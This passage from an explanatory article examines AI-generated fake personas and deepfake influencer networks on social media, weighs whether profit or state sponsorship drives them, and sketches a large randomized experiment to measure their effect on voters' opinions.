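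Graphika found four accounts with a history in Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked influence campaign, that had begun to amplify MAGA-styled personas. China denies interfering in American elections. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked Spamouflage, saw "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation" because he thought its operators were so bad at imitating Americans. AI tools should make that imitation easier, since Sam used them to do it from India in his spare time.

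Government campaigns are often hard to distinguish from businesses. In the Graphika report *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels where AI-generated experts or deepfakes of public figures discussed world affairs. Much of the commentary was factual, but pro-China themes recurred. One invented expert appeared on 154 channels and talked about gold and silver so often that users turned him into a meme. Sadek and Turner thought some operators might be after money, and they could not confirm that the accounts were connected.

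A network aimed at Canadians is even more puzzling. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that made real influencers appear to say things they had not said. Between August and early November 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, mostly about Canada's trade dispute with the United States, and collected 22.1 million plays. One invented story about an ultimatum from Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays. The operators were almost certainly outside North America and had no visible way of making money. They also did not push a consistent message. One video used a man's face to announce that Canada's economy was collapsing, and another used the same man's face to describe Canada building a future beyond the United States.

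| Accounts | Signs of a profit motive | Signs of a government's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Hart | Fanvue sales, tips and T-shirts | None |
| Jessica Foster | Foot pictures and tips | None reported |
| 304 pro-Trump TikTok accounts | TikTok concluded they were spam | TikTok found none |
| Graphika's AI-generated experts | Some | Pro-China themes, but no proof |
| Stolen faces aimed at Canadians | None visible | Foreign operators, purpose unknown |
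| Fake celebrity videos on X | None reported | Members of Congress blame Russia |

Nothing in the reporting on Sam suggests that a government, political campaign or other sponsor was behind him. All the income he describes came from customers, and selling nudes for tips of $10 or $20 would be an unusual way to run a propaganda operation. He also created a liberal counterpart to Emily and abandoned it when it flopped, but that doesn't prove he was independent, since Russian operators posed as both conservatives and liberals in 2016.

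### The left and other countries

The known American personas are mostly on the right. Neither The New York Times nor the researchers it consulted found similar left-leaning networks. The newspaper had set out to track pro-Trump posts, so its count could not show how the two sides compare, but the fact that the researchers found none either makes a large hidden left-wing network less likely.

AFP found anti-Trump AI accounts, including a Facebook page that showed the president riding a tricycle down a rubbish-strewn street. That page is closer to a political cartoon than to an invented woman presented as a potential girlfriend. Better left-wing parallels are the liberal persona that Sam tried without success and the 2023 rage-bait account that used a real Trump supporter's photographs.

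The media researcher Alice Marwick argues that the American right has embraced AI imagery in a way the left has not. Raw Story's *'Right-wing fantasy'* (2026) gives two of the reasons as the Trump administration's closeness to the technology industry and a taste for glossy, flawless people. If Marwick is right, an AI-generated woman fits in better in a conservative feed than in a left-wing one, though this difference may depend on fashion and so could change.

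Outside the United States, people use the technique with whatever subject attracts attention. During the war with Iran, hundreds of AI-generated videos showed Iranian women as soldiers and pilots cheering on their military, although Iran bars women from combat. Silverman and Mantzarlis also cite an ABC News investigation of 20 Facebook pages, mostly based in Vietnam, that targeted Australians with false political stories illustrated with AI images.

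### How to find out

Follower counts and screenshots can't show whether accounts like Emily Hart's change opinions. Researchers would need the platforms' records of who saw which AI-generated personas, linked to surveys of the same people before and after they saw them.

Even that would leave the problem Appel and colleagues ran into, because people who see many such accounts already differ from those who don't. An experiment would avoid this problem. Instagram could withhold recommendations of such accounts from a randomly chosen group of consenting users for several months, leave another group's feeds alone, and record which users in both groups it would have shown them to. Researchers would then survey both groups about policies, feelings towards the other party and the intention to vote. Public records show who voted, though not for whom.

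It would have to be a very large experiment. If opinions on a 100-point scale typically spread about 30 points around the average, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change requires:

people in each group ≈ 16 × (30 ÷ 1)² = 14,400

All 14,400 people in each group would have to be users Instagram would have shown such an account. In 2020, fewer than 2% of American adults on Instagram saw anything from the deceptive networks. If the share were 2% now, researchers would have to recruit about 720,000 people for each group, roughly ten times the number in the whole 2020 survey. Meta could make this much easier by using its records to invite people who were likely to see the accounts.

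A null result would not rule out small effects. If seeing such accounts changed one vote in a thousand among 37 million people, that would be 37,000 votes, but an effect of that size would be far too small for this experiment to detect. Those votes could decide a Senate seat if they were concentrated in one close state, though they would probably change nothing if they were spread across the country.
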